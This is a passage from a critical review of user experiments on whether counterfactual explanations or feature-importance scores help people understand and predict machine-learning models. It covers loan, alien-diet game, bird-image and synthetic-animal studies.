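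The control group saw the model's predictions without explanations. The other groups saw counterfactuals, similar past cases ("nearest neighbors"), "feature importance" or "feature contribution". Researchers usually use "importance" to mean how much a feature matters to the model overall, and "contribution" to mean how much it pushed one prediction up or down. The contribution group is therefore most like people who see LIME or SHAP scores.

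Each person made 32 judgments. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and gave a final answer. This measures whether people changed their minds when they should have. Since they were shown the model's prediction, the task did not test whether they could predict it themselves.

Wang and Yin measured understanding separately, with objective questions in a survey at the end. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of user studies, reports that they found both counterfactuals and feature importance increased people's objective understanding, but this finding does not rank the two.

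A score on such a set of questions also depends on what the questions cover. Someone who has looked at 32 lists of feature scores is well prepared to say which feature matters most, while someone who has looked at 32 counterfactuals is better prepared to say whether a particular edit would flip a prediction. Neither task is the same as predicting the output for a new defendant. A higher total could therefore reflect a match between the explanations and the questions, and it can't be converted into percentage points of prediction accuracy.

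Wang and Yin extended this work to three experiments in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), using models of two levels of complexity. They judged each explanation by whether it helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On tasks that people knew little about, many explanations met none of these criteria. On more familiar tasks, feature contribution met more of them than the other explanations did, even when the model was complex.

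This is the best evidence in favor of feature scores, and the groups in the 2021 experiments were reasonably large, averaging about 156 people for the reoffending task and 112 for the forest task. But counting the criteria that each explanation meets has the same weakness as comparing significant results with nonsignificant ones, because a tiny difference can decide whether an explanation gets full credit for a criterion or none. Two of the three criteria also concern when to trust the model, so feature contribution could meet more criteria without being the better way to learn what the model will predict.

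Prior knowledge plausibly matters because a score such as "number of previous offenses: +0.2" is easier to use if the reader already has a view about how previous offenses matter and can adjust it. Most people have no such view about soil types. On the unfamiliar task, many explanations of several kinds seem to have been of little use, although counterfactuals might have been expected to depend less on prior knowledge because they state a concrete change and its result.

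### A different agent for every question

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared even more kinds of explanation. In their study, 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters, such as what someone would prefer or do next, with suggestions from a virtual agent. Seven groups each got a different kind of explanation and an eighth got none, so the groups averaged only about 36 people. The counterfactual group read which answer was second most likely and how the story would have to change to make it the most likely. The feature-importance group saw a relevance score for each feature of the story.

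The groups did not differ significantly in their accuracy on the questions or in how often they accepted the agent's suggestions. Röber and colleagues nonetheless cite this experiment among those in which counterfactuals improved objectively measured performance. The groups were so small that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

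Participants in this experiment did not predict what the agent would suggest, and such a test would have been hard to design. Silva and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand and told participants that a new agent was giving the advice each time, so there was no single system whose behavior people could learn. The agent was also wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions, and on those its explanation supported the wrong answer.

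In the results, "simulatability" is the name of a group of survey items. People rated their agreement with statements such as "I am able to follow the agent's decision-making process step-by-step." Such ratings measure whether people *feel* able to predict a system. Ratings for the whole survey correlated only weakly with accuracy (*ρ* = .15), which meant finding the right answer to the questions.

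Counterfactuals had the highest average rating, 177 out of a possible 210, compared with 167 for feature importance and 158 for no explanation. People rated them significantly higher than no explanation (*p* = .012), and Silva and colleagues report no such result for feature importance. The 10-point difference between counterfactuals and feature importance doesn't show that people preferred counterfactuals, because a rough 95% interval for it, calculated from the raw averages and standard deviations, runs from about −3 to 23. People rated only one kind of explanation, a table of answer probabilities, significantly below the others.

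### Loans that people found harder to judge

In other experiments, people have tended to like counterfactuals more than they learned from them. Cau and Spano (2025) found nearly the reverse in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They had 288 people approve or reject eight loan requests with no AI, with only an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation: similar cases, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals.

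People found the counterfactuals harder to understand. Yet according to the abstract, counterfactuals improved the overall accuracy of people's decisions, while feature-based explanations did not improve it compared with the other conditions. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people rely on it more and reduced their mental effort.

The gains in reliance and accuracy are partly the same result. A loan decision has only two possible answers, so when the AI is right, people decide correctly only if they follow it. Any explanation that makes people more deferential will raise accuracy on those loans, but will lower it on loans the AI gets wrong unless people can tell the two apart. In their list of findings, Cau and Spano write more cautiously that counterfactuals were "potentially improving overall accuracy."

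The lower effort can also be interpreted in two ways. The counterfactual may have made deciding easier by pointing people to the feature that mattered, or people may have given up on an explanation they found confusing and accepted the AI's answer. The experiment measured participants' loan decisions, so it can't show whether seeing counterfactuals would have made them better at predicting the AI's decision on a ninth application.

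This result adds to the case against choosing explanations by how understandable people say they are. Silva's participants gave counterfactuals their highest ratings, so the low ratings in this study may have been due more to the wording or the loans than to counterfactuals themselves.

Other comparisons have looked at reliance among people closer to the eventual users. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an experiment in which seven therapists and ten laypeople used an AI to help them assess how well stroke survivors could move. The experiment tested whether counterfactuals would make people think harder and rely less on the AI's wrong advice. Each participant saw both counterfactuals and feature-importance scores, a within-subjects design that makes better use of 17 people than dividing them into groups.

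### Which is better for predicting a model

No experiment has yet shown a reliable difference between counterfactuals and feature-importance scores in how well people predict a model's behavior. The most direct test is Röber and colleagues' second block, which found no significant difference between any of the groups. Hase and Bansal's much smaller experiment did not detect a difference between LIME and decision-boundary explanations either.

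These effect sizes can't be combined into a single estimate because the studies measured different outcomes. Hase and Bansal measured the percentage of correct predictions of a class, while Röber and colleagues measured the error in a predicted price. Wang and Yin used understanding scores, Silva used ratings, and Cau and Spano used loan decisions. The explanations also differed. Hase and Bansal showed participants a path of several edits, while Röber and colleagues showed a single change or range.

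Feature-importance methods also differ from one another. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people predicted the model better with LIME than with SHAP, though it examined counterfactual examples only as an addition to feature scores. A counterfactual might therefore help people more than one method and less than the other. Röber and colleagues used SHAP, whose scores are hard to apply to a new house without knowing the averages behind them. LIME's weights, or a plain statement of how much each square meter adds, might have helped people more. Counterfactuals vary at least as much, since the designer chooses the distance measure, the features that may change and the width of an interval.

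## Learning from repeated attempts and from several counterfactuals

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the cases, and each explanation usually gave one alternative for one case. Even 40 such explanations about drink-driving raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. People might learn more about a model's general behavior if they could choose the inputs themselves, act on a counterfactual and see the result. They might also learn more if each explanation showed several alternatives, or one alternative that applied to several cases.

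### Feeding the shubs

In *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) used a browser game to test learning by trial and error. Players look after a pack of aliens called shubs. In each of 12 rounds, they choose how many leaves, from zero to six, to feed the shubs from each of five plants. That allows 16,807 diets, and players have no prior knowledge of which are healthy, whereas they would have some about alcohol. A model predicts how well the shubs will do on the chosen diet, and the pack grows or shrinks by up to ten shubs based on that prediction.

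After every second round, players see a summary of their last two diets and the results. Players in the counterfactual group also see, for each of those diets, an alternative that would have worked better. If a diet was already about as good as possible, they instead read that they were close to the best solution. The control group sees only the summary.

The model is a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of if-then questions. Kuhl and colleagues trained it on data that followed a rule they had made up. In one experiment, growth increased with each leaf of plant 2, from one leaf to five, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four leaves of plant 5. The pattern did not hold for a sixth leaf of plant 2, so players couldn't win just by adding more of it. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect.

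Under this three-plant rule, about one diet in 57 is ideal. The other experiment dropped the condition on plant 5, and about one diet in 25 is ideal under the resulting two-plant rule.

### With and without counterfactuals

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 45 people for each experiment and excluded those who failed attention checks or gave the same answers throughout. With the three-plant rule, the 20 remaining players who saw counterfactuals gradually built up their packs, while the 19 in the control group made no visible progress and all finished with two shubs, the minimum the game allowed. The groups differed significantly from round 9 onwards. With the two-plant rule, some of the 21 control players increased their packs, but the 22 players who saw counterfactuals were significantly ahead from round 5.

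These effects are large, but smaller than the paper's figures suggest. For the rounds with significant differences, Kuhl and colleagues report standardized differences of at least 1.7 with the three-plant rule and 1.5 with the two-plant rule. Their test statistics imply that these minimums are closer to 0.8 and 0.7 when measured against the variation between people. Both are still larger than the effect of about 0.6 for the drink-driving app.

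The scoring also affects the shape of the learning curves. Pack size is a running total, so a player who finds a good diet gains up to ten shubs in every later round, and her lead keeps growing even if she learns nothing more. Among players who do badly, the minimum pack size of two shubs hides learning. Two terrible meals take a pack from 20 to the minimum, and a control player who then moved from a terrible diet to a merely poor one would still have two shubs. Because control players may have made progress that the score could not register, Kuhl and colleagues go too far in concluding that counterfactuals made learning possible rather than just helping it. A better measure would be how much each diet would have changed the pack without the minimum.

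Lim and colleagues, by contrast, had found little benefit from counterfactual-style explanations of an abstract system. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the game worked better because players had a goal and could act on each explanation, instead of reading a series of explanations and then taking a test. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that interaction was the reason. To test this, researchers would have to have one group play the game and another watch a recording of someone else playing it, with the same diets and counterfactuals.

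### Small changes and realistic ones

A counterfactual can show the smallest change that gives a better result, or a larger change that leads to a more realistic input. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used an earlier version of the game to compare the two. One group saw the *closest* counterfactuals, which changed the player's diet as little as possible. The other saw *plausible* counterfactuals, which the program chose only from diets in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to teach people more. They analyzed the results of 74 players, 40 with closest counterfactuals and 34 with plausible ones.

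Instead, players shown closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in rounds 11 and 12, though not before. The difference in round 11 (*p* = .012) would not remain significant after correcting for testing 12 rounds, but the one in round 12 (*p* < .001) would. Players did not notice any difference in quality, giving average helpfulness ratings of 3.70 to closest counterfactuals and 3.64 to plausible ones.

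This is weaker evidence than it seems, because this version of the game multiplied the pack by the model's output, a number between 0 and 2. A player who doubled her pack in each of the last five rounds would have ended with 32 times as many shubs, and a player who found the same diet one round earlier would have ended with 64 times as many. In their 2023 paper, Kuhl and colleagues explain that they switched to addition because a few people with enormous packs could have had too much influence on the results. The 2022 difference appeared only in the last two rounds, when such players would have had the most influence. Kuhl and colleagues also excluded 16 of the 50 players in the plausible group and 10 of the 50 in the closest group, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

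The experiment was also poorly suited to testing the main advantages of plausible counterfactuals, which are that they avoid regions where the model behaves oddly and show what typical cases look like. The training data in the game were a sample of all possible diets, with no typical combinations for players to learn. A "plausible" diet was therefore just one that happened to be in the sample. It was usually further from the diet the player had chosen, so the player had a larger change to take in.

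Kuhl and colleagues point out that players with no knowledge of the alien world would find every diet equally likely at first. They suggest that closest counterfactuals may have felt more plausible because they resembled the player's own choice. A diet that differs from one's own in one or two numbers is also easier to remember.

### Better meals and worse ones

A counterfactual can also describe a change for the worse. The loan applicant could learn that she would have been approved with an income of 50, while an approved applicant could learn that she would have been refused with an income of 45. Both give information about the decision boundary, so they should be about equally useful for predicting the model's behavior.

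In *For Better or Worse* (2023), Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer had 161 people play the game with no explanation or with counterfactuals that described better diets, worse diets or a mixture of both. Players who saw better diets did significantly better than those who saw the other kinds. Those who saw a mixture did better than those who saw only worse diets or no explanation. Kuhl and colleagues think an explanation helps most when it fits the task. The task was to make the pack grow, so descriptions of better diets fit it best.

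This makes it risky to apply the game's results to prediction. Someone predicting a lender's decisions needs to know about refusals as much as approvals, so descriptions of worse outcomes might be as useful to her as descriptions of better ones. A designer who chose explanations by how well people played the game would leave out the descriptions of worse outcomes.

### Naming the plants

At the end of the game, players said which of the five plants were relevant to the pack's growth and, in a separate question, which were irrelevant. Kuhl and colleagues scored each answer out of five for accuracy, so random answers would average 2.5. The table gives the average scores for those 2022 and 2023 experiments that have full results for both questions.

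| Experiment | Group | People | Relevant plants | Irrelevant plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-plant rule (2023) | No explanation | 19 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Three-plant rule (2023) | Counterfactuals | 19 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Two-plant rule (2023) | No explanation | 21 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Two-plant rule (2023) | Counterfactuals | 22 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Closest or plausible (2022) | Closest | 40 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Closest or plausible (2022) | Plausible | 34 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

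Counterfactuals made a significant difference to these answers only with the three-plant rule (*p* = .001 for relevant plants and *p* = .009 for irrelevant ones). With the two-plant rule, the counterfactual group fed its shubs far better than the control group but was no better at naming the plants that mattered. In the 2022 experiment, players with plausible counterfactuals had smaller packs but scored slightly, though not significantly, higher at naming plants.

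The scores are also low in absolute terms. A chance level of 2.5 implies that leaving a plant unticked counts as an answer. If so, a player who thought all five plants mattered would have scored 3 on both questions under the three-plant rule, about the same as the average player with counterfactuals. A player who thought none mattered would have scored 3 on both under the two-plant rule. The averages therefore give little reason to think that most players could tell the relevant plants from the rest.

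However, the total can hide real knowledge. With the two-plant rule, everyone in the counterfactual group knew that plant 2 was relevant, compared with 57% of the control group. Plant 2 determined how much the shubs grew, so its relevance was the most useful single fact. Players with counterfactuals seem to have learned the main effect but not the conditions under which it applied. In *For Better or Worse*, players who saw better diets also had more explicit knowledge of the system than those who saw worse diets, so good play and knowledge of the rule sometimes go together.

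### What a growing pack shows

Success in the game shows that a player has learned what to do, but it is weaker evidence that she understands the model than correct predictions for inputs someone else has chosen. Suppose a player discovers that the pack thrives on five leaves of plant 2, one of plant 4 and four of plant 5. She can repeat this diet until the game ends and get an excellent score without knowing that plants 1 and 3 make no difference, or that two more leaves of plant 4 would ruin the diet. A prediction test would include cases like these.

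Players with counterfactuals could also do well by copying them. Each counterfactual is a better diet than the one the player chose, so a player could enter it in the next round, copy the next one too, and improve without knowing why. The control group had nothing to copy. Hase and Bansal warned about explanations that contain the answers to the test, and these counterfactuals raise a similar problem because they give players a good next move.

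Copying probably doesn't explain the players' whole advantage. They saw their first counterfactuals after round 2, so if all of them had copied faithfully in the experiment with the three-plant rule, they would probably have outperformed the control group before round 9. They were also better than the control group at naming the plants in that experiment. But some copying would still make the effect on understanding look larger than it was.

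Kuhl and colleagues think it very unlikely that people could form an accurate picture of the whole system from a few explanations that each concern a single decision. They also warn that some players may form a wrong idea after the first feedback and then look only for evidence that supports it.

A short test after the last round would help to settle the matter. Players could see 20 diets they hadn't tried and say whether each would make the pack grow or shrink. Half of the diets should make it grow, since otherwise players could score well by always answering "shrink". If the counterfactual group did much better than the control group, that would be good evidence that people had learned how the model behaves in general.

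Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, adapted the game so that players could influence the suggestions by setting a range for each plant. A program then searched for a healthy diet within those ranges. Of the 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment successfully, including 24 in a control group without explanations. The others received counterfactuals from one of two programs, UFCE or DiCE. Suffian and colleagues report that UFCE's explanations improved task performance, comprehension, satisfaction and trust, and that players relied on its suggestions more than on DiCE's.

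Both programs took the players' ranges into account, so the experiment can't show whether letting people influence counterfactuals is better than giving them counterfactuals without their input. Following UFCE's suggestions more often would also raise a player's score without necessarily improving her understanding.

### Ranges for large errors

Other researchers have tried to put more information into each explanation. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) explains large errors made by a model that forecasts sales. When a forecast is badly wrong, the method generates many random variations of the input to find feature values that would have led to a reasonable forecast. It then shows these values, along with the general direction in which each feature affects sales. The explanation contrasts the large error (the fact) with a reasonable forecast (the foil).

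In a study by Lucic and colleagues with 75 participants, people who had these explanations correctly answered 81.1% of objective questions about the model's predictions. No control group answered the same questions, so we don't know how much the explanations affected accuracy. The study did use a control group to compare attitudes to the model, and people who saw explanations reported understanding its large errors significantly better.

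People could see the explanations when they answered, so this wasn't a transfer test either. If an explanation gives 50 to 70 as the range of incomes that lead to a reasonable prediction, a reader only has to check whether 55 is in that range. The 81.1% therefore shows that people can use such ranges while they can see them, but Röber and colleagues' interval counterfactuals did not significantly improve predictions people made without them in view.

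### One change for a whole group

A *group counterfactual* gives a single change that would flip the prediction for several similar cases. For example, the lender that requires an income of at least 20 plus twice the debt might refuse three applicants with incomes of 40, 42 and 44 and debts of 15, 18 and 16. From separate counterfactuals, they would learn that they could have got the loan with debts of 10, 11 and 12 respectively. From a group counterfactual, all three would learn that they could have got it with a debt of 10.

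The group counterfactual is easier to remember and shows that the same change works for more than one person, but it leaves out the trade-off between income and debt. A careful reader could work out from the separate counterfactuals that each extra 2 units of income make up for 1 unit of debt. She learns from the group counterfactual only that a debt of 10 is low enough for people with these incomes. Group counterfactuals should therefore help people predict clear-cut cases but not borderline ones.

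Warren, Delaney, Guéret and Keane tested group counterfactuals on 207 people in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023). They measured people's accuracy, confidence, satisfaction and trust, and describe the improvement in understanding as modest but definite. Their *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (2024) also includes a user test of the method. One would expect a modest gain if people mainly have trouble combining separate explanations, since a group counterfactual does some of the combining for them. Researchers would need to report accuracy separately for clear-cut cases and close calls to check whether the method makes people's predictions worse near the boundary.

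### Many counterfactuals for the same case

Another option is to show several counterfactuals for the same case. *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) compared this with showing only one, in a study of loan decisions with 112 people. According to *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026), people who explored several counterfactuals had better objective understanding than people who saw one, felt that they understood more, and were more satisfied.

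Bove and colleagues' objective score measured how well people understood the explanations, not how well they could predict decisions about new applicants. Someone who has read about three ways to get a loan has more information to draw on when answering questions than someone who has read about one. Having that information helps an applicant, but it doesn't show that she has learned how the lender behaves in general.

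Kölmel and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to testing that. They gave 64 students of technical subjects 30 minutes to explore a classifier with five features, labeled A to E. The classifier was a random forest trained on data in which A, B and C determined the class, with some random noise. D and E were related to each other but had no effect on the class. Participants could choose any of ten starting inputs and ask for ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked.

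The three groups differed in who controlled the search. One group used sliders to make the program more or less likely to change each feature, or to exclude a feature. The program set the sliders at random for another group and kept the settings fixed for the third. In earlier studies of interactive explanations, people with more control had often also received more information, so Kölmel and colleagues let participants in every group generate as many counterfactuals as they wanted.

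After exploring, participants took a ten-point test. They had to say which features affected the outcome, predict the class of three new inputs, and choose the change most likely to flip the prediction for two others. The average score was 7.7 with either fixed or random settings and 7.4 with sliders, so control did not improve objective understanding. A rough 95% interval for the effect of sliders compared with fixed settings is a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.6.

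Every participant saw counterfactuals before taking the test, so the explanation effect is again unknown. But guessing every answer would earn about 4.7 points on average, and participants had few other ways to learn. All ten starting inputs had the same predicted class, so they showed what one class looked like but not what would change the prediction. The scores are therefore some evidence that people can learn a model's general behavior from many counterfactuals. This evidence is more direct than the Alien Zoo's, since participants had to answer questions about inputs they hadn't chosen. But half the points were for identifying the relevant features, and people without a technical background might do worse.

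More counterfactuals did not obviously help beyond a certain point. Judging by Kölmel and colleagues' totals, people with fixed settings asked for roughly 30 sets on average. People in the other two groups asked for more than 70 but did not score higher. Even 30 sets contain 300 counterfactuals, though many were probably similar, and five well-chosen boundary points are enough to determine a flat boundary over five features. The remaining mistakes are therefore more likely to come from difficulty combining the information than from a lack of it.

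The sliders seem to have made that harder. People who used them reported the most frustration and mental demand. They excluded features about a third of the time, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task. They rated their own understanding at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people with fixed settings, although the two groups did about equally well on the test.

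## Contrastive explanations of images and text

A counterfactual about a loan is easy to state because income and debt have names and the change is a number. A photograph contains thousands of pixel values, and a reader couldn't make sense of a list of the ones to change. Designers of image explanations therefore have to show the change, and the viewer has to notice it and work out what it means. Text has a milder version of this problem, as Hase and Bansal's edited movie reviews showed, because readers know what the words mean but not how a model treats one word compared with another.

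### Swapping parts of two photographs

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes the changes from real photographs. Suppose a network labels a picture of a bird "Crested Auklet" and someone wants to know why it didn't label it "Red Faced Cormorant". The program takes a second picture, the *distractor*, that the network does label as a cormorant. It then searches for parts of the distractor that would shift the network's output towards "cormorant" if they replaced parts of the first picture. For these two birds, it selects the beaks.

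The swap happens partway through the network. The early layers turn a picture into a coarse grid, with 7 × 7 cells in the bird network, and describe each cell with 512 numbers. The later layers turn the grid into a score for each species. If *f*(*I*) is the grid for the original picture and *f*(*I′*) the grid for the distractor, the edited grid is

$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

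Here *P* rearranges the distractor's cells, so that a cell from any position can go into any other, and *a* is a list with a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The program finds them as follows:

1. It tries replacing each of the 49 cells in the original with each of the 49 cells in the distractor, which makes 2,401 possible swaps.
2. It keeps the swap that most raises the score for "cormorant".
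3. It repeats the search without the cells it has already used, until "cormorant" scores higher than "auklet".

Changing the network's answer to a randomly chosen species took an average of 7.4 swaps, and changing it to a similar-looking one took 5.3. Goyal and colleagues' bird illustrations show only the first swap. A viewer who sees two highlighted beaks might conclude that a different beak would have been enough, but the network usually needed several more swaps. A picture of the first swap is a contrastive explanation but often not a counterfactual one, because the prediction hasn't changed yet.

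The highlighted region depends heavily on the alternative. When Goyal and colleagues replaced one distractor picture with another of the same species, the program chose the same cell in the original picture 78% of the time. When the new distractor showed a different species, it chose the same cell 42% of the time. Miller's account of explanation would predict this, since the features that distinguish an auklet from a cormorant may not distinguish it from a gull.

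The two highlighted regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time, and in one example the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) deals with this by allowing swaps only between matching parts. It also uses several distractor pictures, which reduces the number of swaps needed.

### Learning to tell the birds apart

Goyal and colleagues then tested whether the highlighted regions could help people learn to recognize birds. In each session, a participant learned to tell apart two species, labeled Alpha and Bravo. She first sorted nine training pictures with an example of each species in view, and got feedback after each wrong answer. She then sorted five new pictures from memory, without feedback. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, each did about six sessions.

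The feedback came in three versions. One told people only that they were wrong. Another also highlighted the region that mattered most for the network's prediction, using a method called Grad-CAM, which is the image equivalent of a feature-importance explanation. The third highlighted the regions that the swapping program had chosen. Average test accuracy was 71.09% with no explanation, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 78.77% with counterfactual regions. (Delaney and colleagues give the last figure as 77.8%.)

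These differences are encouraging but not statistically significant at the usual level. Goyal and colleagues report 87% confidence that counterfactual regions were better than no explanation and 51% confidence that they were better than Grad-CAM, which correspond to *p*-values of about .13 and .49. They say the comparison with Grad-CAM needs further study. In a smaller experiment with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactual regions. This agrees with the main result, but nine people are too few to add much evidence.

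People saw explanations only after mistakes, so the explanations had few chances to work. Someone who sorted six of the nine training pictures correctly would have seen only three. The counterfactual feedback also included a picture of the other species in the most similar pose available, so some of its advantage may have come from comparing two well-matched birds, which people could do without any highlighting.

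Even a clear success would have shown that people had learned to recognize birds, not to predict the network. The network was right about 79% of the time, so a test of whether people can predict it would have to include images it gets wrong, such as auklets it calls cormorants, and ask people which label the network will give. *SCOUT* (2020) and *Making Heads or Tails* also use counterfactual image explanations to teach people labels. *Making Heads or Tails* reports teaching bird species better than earlier methods did, and attributes the improvement to matching body parts.

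### Other people's drawings

A designer can also provide a contrast without editing the picture. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tried this with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people sketch an object and a program tries to recognize it. Some users saw *normative* explanations, which are other people's drawings of the same object, such as an avocado. Others saw *comparative* explanations, which are similar drawings of different objects, such as pears or potatoes.

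When the program failed to recognize a drawing, people who saw normative explanations felt they understood the program better and thought it was more capable. Comparative explanations did not reliably improve people's opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these explanations sometimes exposed the program's limitations and surprised people. Delaney and colleagues suggest that they also didn't give users one clear alternative to think about, because they could show drawings of up to three different objects at once, such as pears, potatoes and light bulbs.

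A pear that someone else drew is also a weak form of contrast. It differs from the user's avocado in many ways, and nothing shows which of them matter to the program. A true counterfactual would be the user's own avocado, changed just enough for the program to recognize it. The result is therefore not strong evidence against counterfactual images.

Cai and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the program, so their result isn't evidence about prediction. Examples can change that feeling without improving understanding. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) found that people judged a classifier's mistakes to be more correct when they saw similar cases as explanations. They may have learned why the mistakes happened, or they may just have become more forgiving.

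### Ten groups and five test pictures

*CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) reports the largest gains for counterfactual image explanations. To explain why a network chose one class rather than another, its program finds the smallest set of recognizable features, such as a zebra's stripes or a dog's pointed ears, that could be added or removed to change the answer. Using these features addresses the problem that pixels have no names, and the paper reports that the method significantly outperforms others.

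One of their measures was how far people agreed with the model's predictions on test pictures, which is closer to simulatability than sorting birds is. According to Delaney and colleagues, the groups who saw counterfactual explanations did 30% to 40% better on this measure and on a satisfaction measure than people who saw none. But there seem to have been two separate experiments, one with 20 experts and one with 60 non-experts, each divided among ten groups. Each group would then have had only two experts or six non-experts, and each person answered questions about only five test pictures.

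Each expert group gave only ten answers, from two experts judging five pictures. Even if every expert had a 60% chance of being right on every picture, whatever the explanation, the best and worst of ten such groups would typically differ by nearly 50 percentage points. The non-expert groups, with 30 answers each, are less affected by chance. But if they all saw the same five pictures, those pictures may happen to have suited one kind of explanation.

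The training may also have favored counterfactual explanations. As Delaney and colleagues read the procedure, people saw the model's answers for 15 pictures and had to name an alternative class for each, without being told whether they were right. This task would come naturally to groups who had been reading about alternative classes, but ordinary highlights would give the other groups little help with it. So many features of the design could have produced the gains that we can infer almost nothing from them about how much counterfactual images help.

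### Peekies and Stretchies

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find out which features of an image a classifier relies on. With photographs, nobody knows the right answer for certain, so they wrote a program that draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, and controls every feature of the picture.

Both animals consist of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair points inward on a Peeky and outward on a Stretchy, except in a narrow range of positions where the animal could be either. Sixt and colleagues also built in two biases:

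- **Color** helped with the ambiguous animals. When the legs were no guide, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. For animals with clear leg positions, color gradually became random.
- **Block shape** went along with the legs but added nothing. Clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape was random when the legs were ambiguous.

The background color and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

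A network may not use every pattern in its training data, so Sixt and colleagues changed one feature at a time and recorded how the network's output changed. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, color 7.1% and shape 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but a redder background was about as likely to push the network towards Peeky as towards Stretchy. The right answers were therefore that legs, color and shape were relevant, and background and posture were not.

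The network was an *invertible* one, which means that its internal description of a picture can be turned back into exactly that picture. It first converts a picture *x* into a list of numbers, *z* = *φ*(*x*), and then computes a score:

$$f(x) = w^{\mathsf T} z + b$$

To make a counterfactual, the program adds a multiple of the weights, *αw*, to *z* and converts the result back into a picture. The score rises by *α* times the sum of the squared weights. With two weights, 3 and 4, that sum is 25, so an *α* of 0.2 raises the score by 5 and would bring a picture with a score of −5 to the boundary. The boundary is flat in terms of *z*, and adding *αw* is the shortest way across it. The viewer gets a picture instead of a list of weights because the boundary can curve a lot in terms of pixels.

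Each participant in the counterfactual group saw rows of pictures in which one animal changed step by step from a Peeky to a Stretchy. The network classified the animal with certainty at both ends of the row. These rows closely resemble Hase and Bansal's decision-boundary explanations, except that the columns are labeled by the network's certainty instead of exact scores.

Sixt and colleagues compared these rows with two alternatives. The *baseline* was 50 pictures sorted into five columns by the network's score, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. *Concept* explanations showed sets of pictures with highlights on the regions that activated some internal pattern of the network. All groups of participants saw the same number of pictures. This is a demanding comparison because the baseline also contains plenty of information about the network, so counterfactuals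 have to help more than simply seeing how the network scores pictures.

In a first study, 43 people used the baseline, and 86% correctly said that the legs were relevant, but only 49% correctly said that color was, which left room for improvement. The main study had 240 new participants, 80 for each kind of explanation, all with academic degrees. They watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and then judged whether each of five features was relevant, with a bonus for each right answer. Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written reasons showed serious misunderstandings or contained copied text, which left 192. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly.

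| Feature | Right answer | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Baseline (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Color | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the sorted pictures (*p* = .441). They helped people judge the legs (*p* < .001) and color (*p* = .033), the bias that people found hardest to see in the baseline. But people who saw counterfactuals were significantly worse at judging the background (*p* = .033). Sixt and colleagues had not planned these single-feature comparisons, though they corrected for the number of tests.

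Concept explanations did far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Color and shape occupy the same part of the picture, so a highlighted region cannot show which of them matters. LIME and Grad-CAM highlights have the same limitation. Some people expected the network to highlight only the legs if the legs were relevant, but found that it always highlighted at least the whole animal. A row of counterfactuals can show the color changing while everything else stays roughly the same.

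The exclusions make the overall result a little less favorable to counterfactuals. Sixt and colleagues removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group but only 9 of the 80 in the baseline group. If people were excluded partly for misunderstanding the explanation, the counterfactual group was filtered more heavily for people who understood it. If the excluded people had scored 50%, both groups would have averaged about 77%.

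### What people noticed in the background

The errors about the background clearly arose because the background in the counterfactual pictures changed very slightly along with the animal. To measure this change, Sixt and colleagues trained another network to estimate the features of each picture. Along an average row, the animal's color changed by 0.440 and the background color by 0.045, about a tenth as much.

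In their written answers, 29 people said that they saw no change in the background and called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed the change. Of these, 12 wrongly concluded from it that the background was relevant, and 9 thought it too slight to matter.

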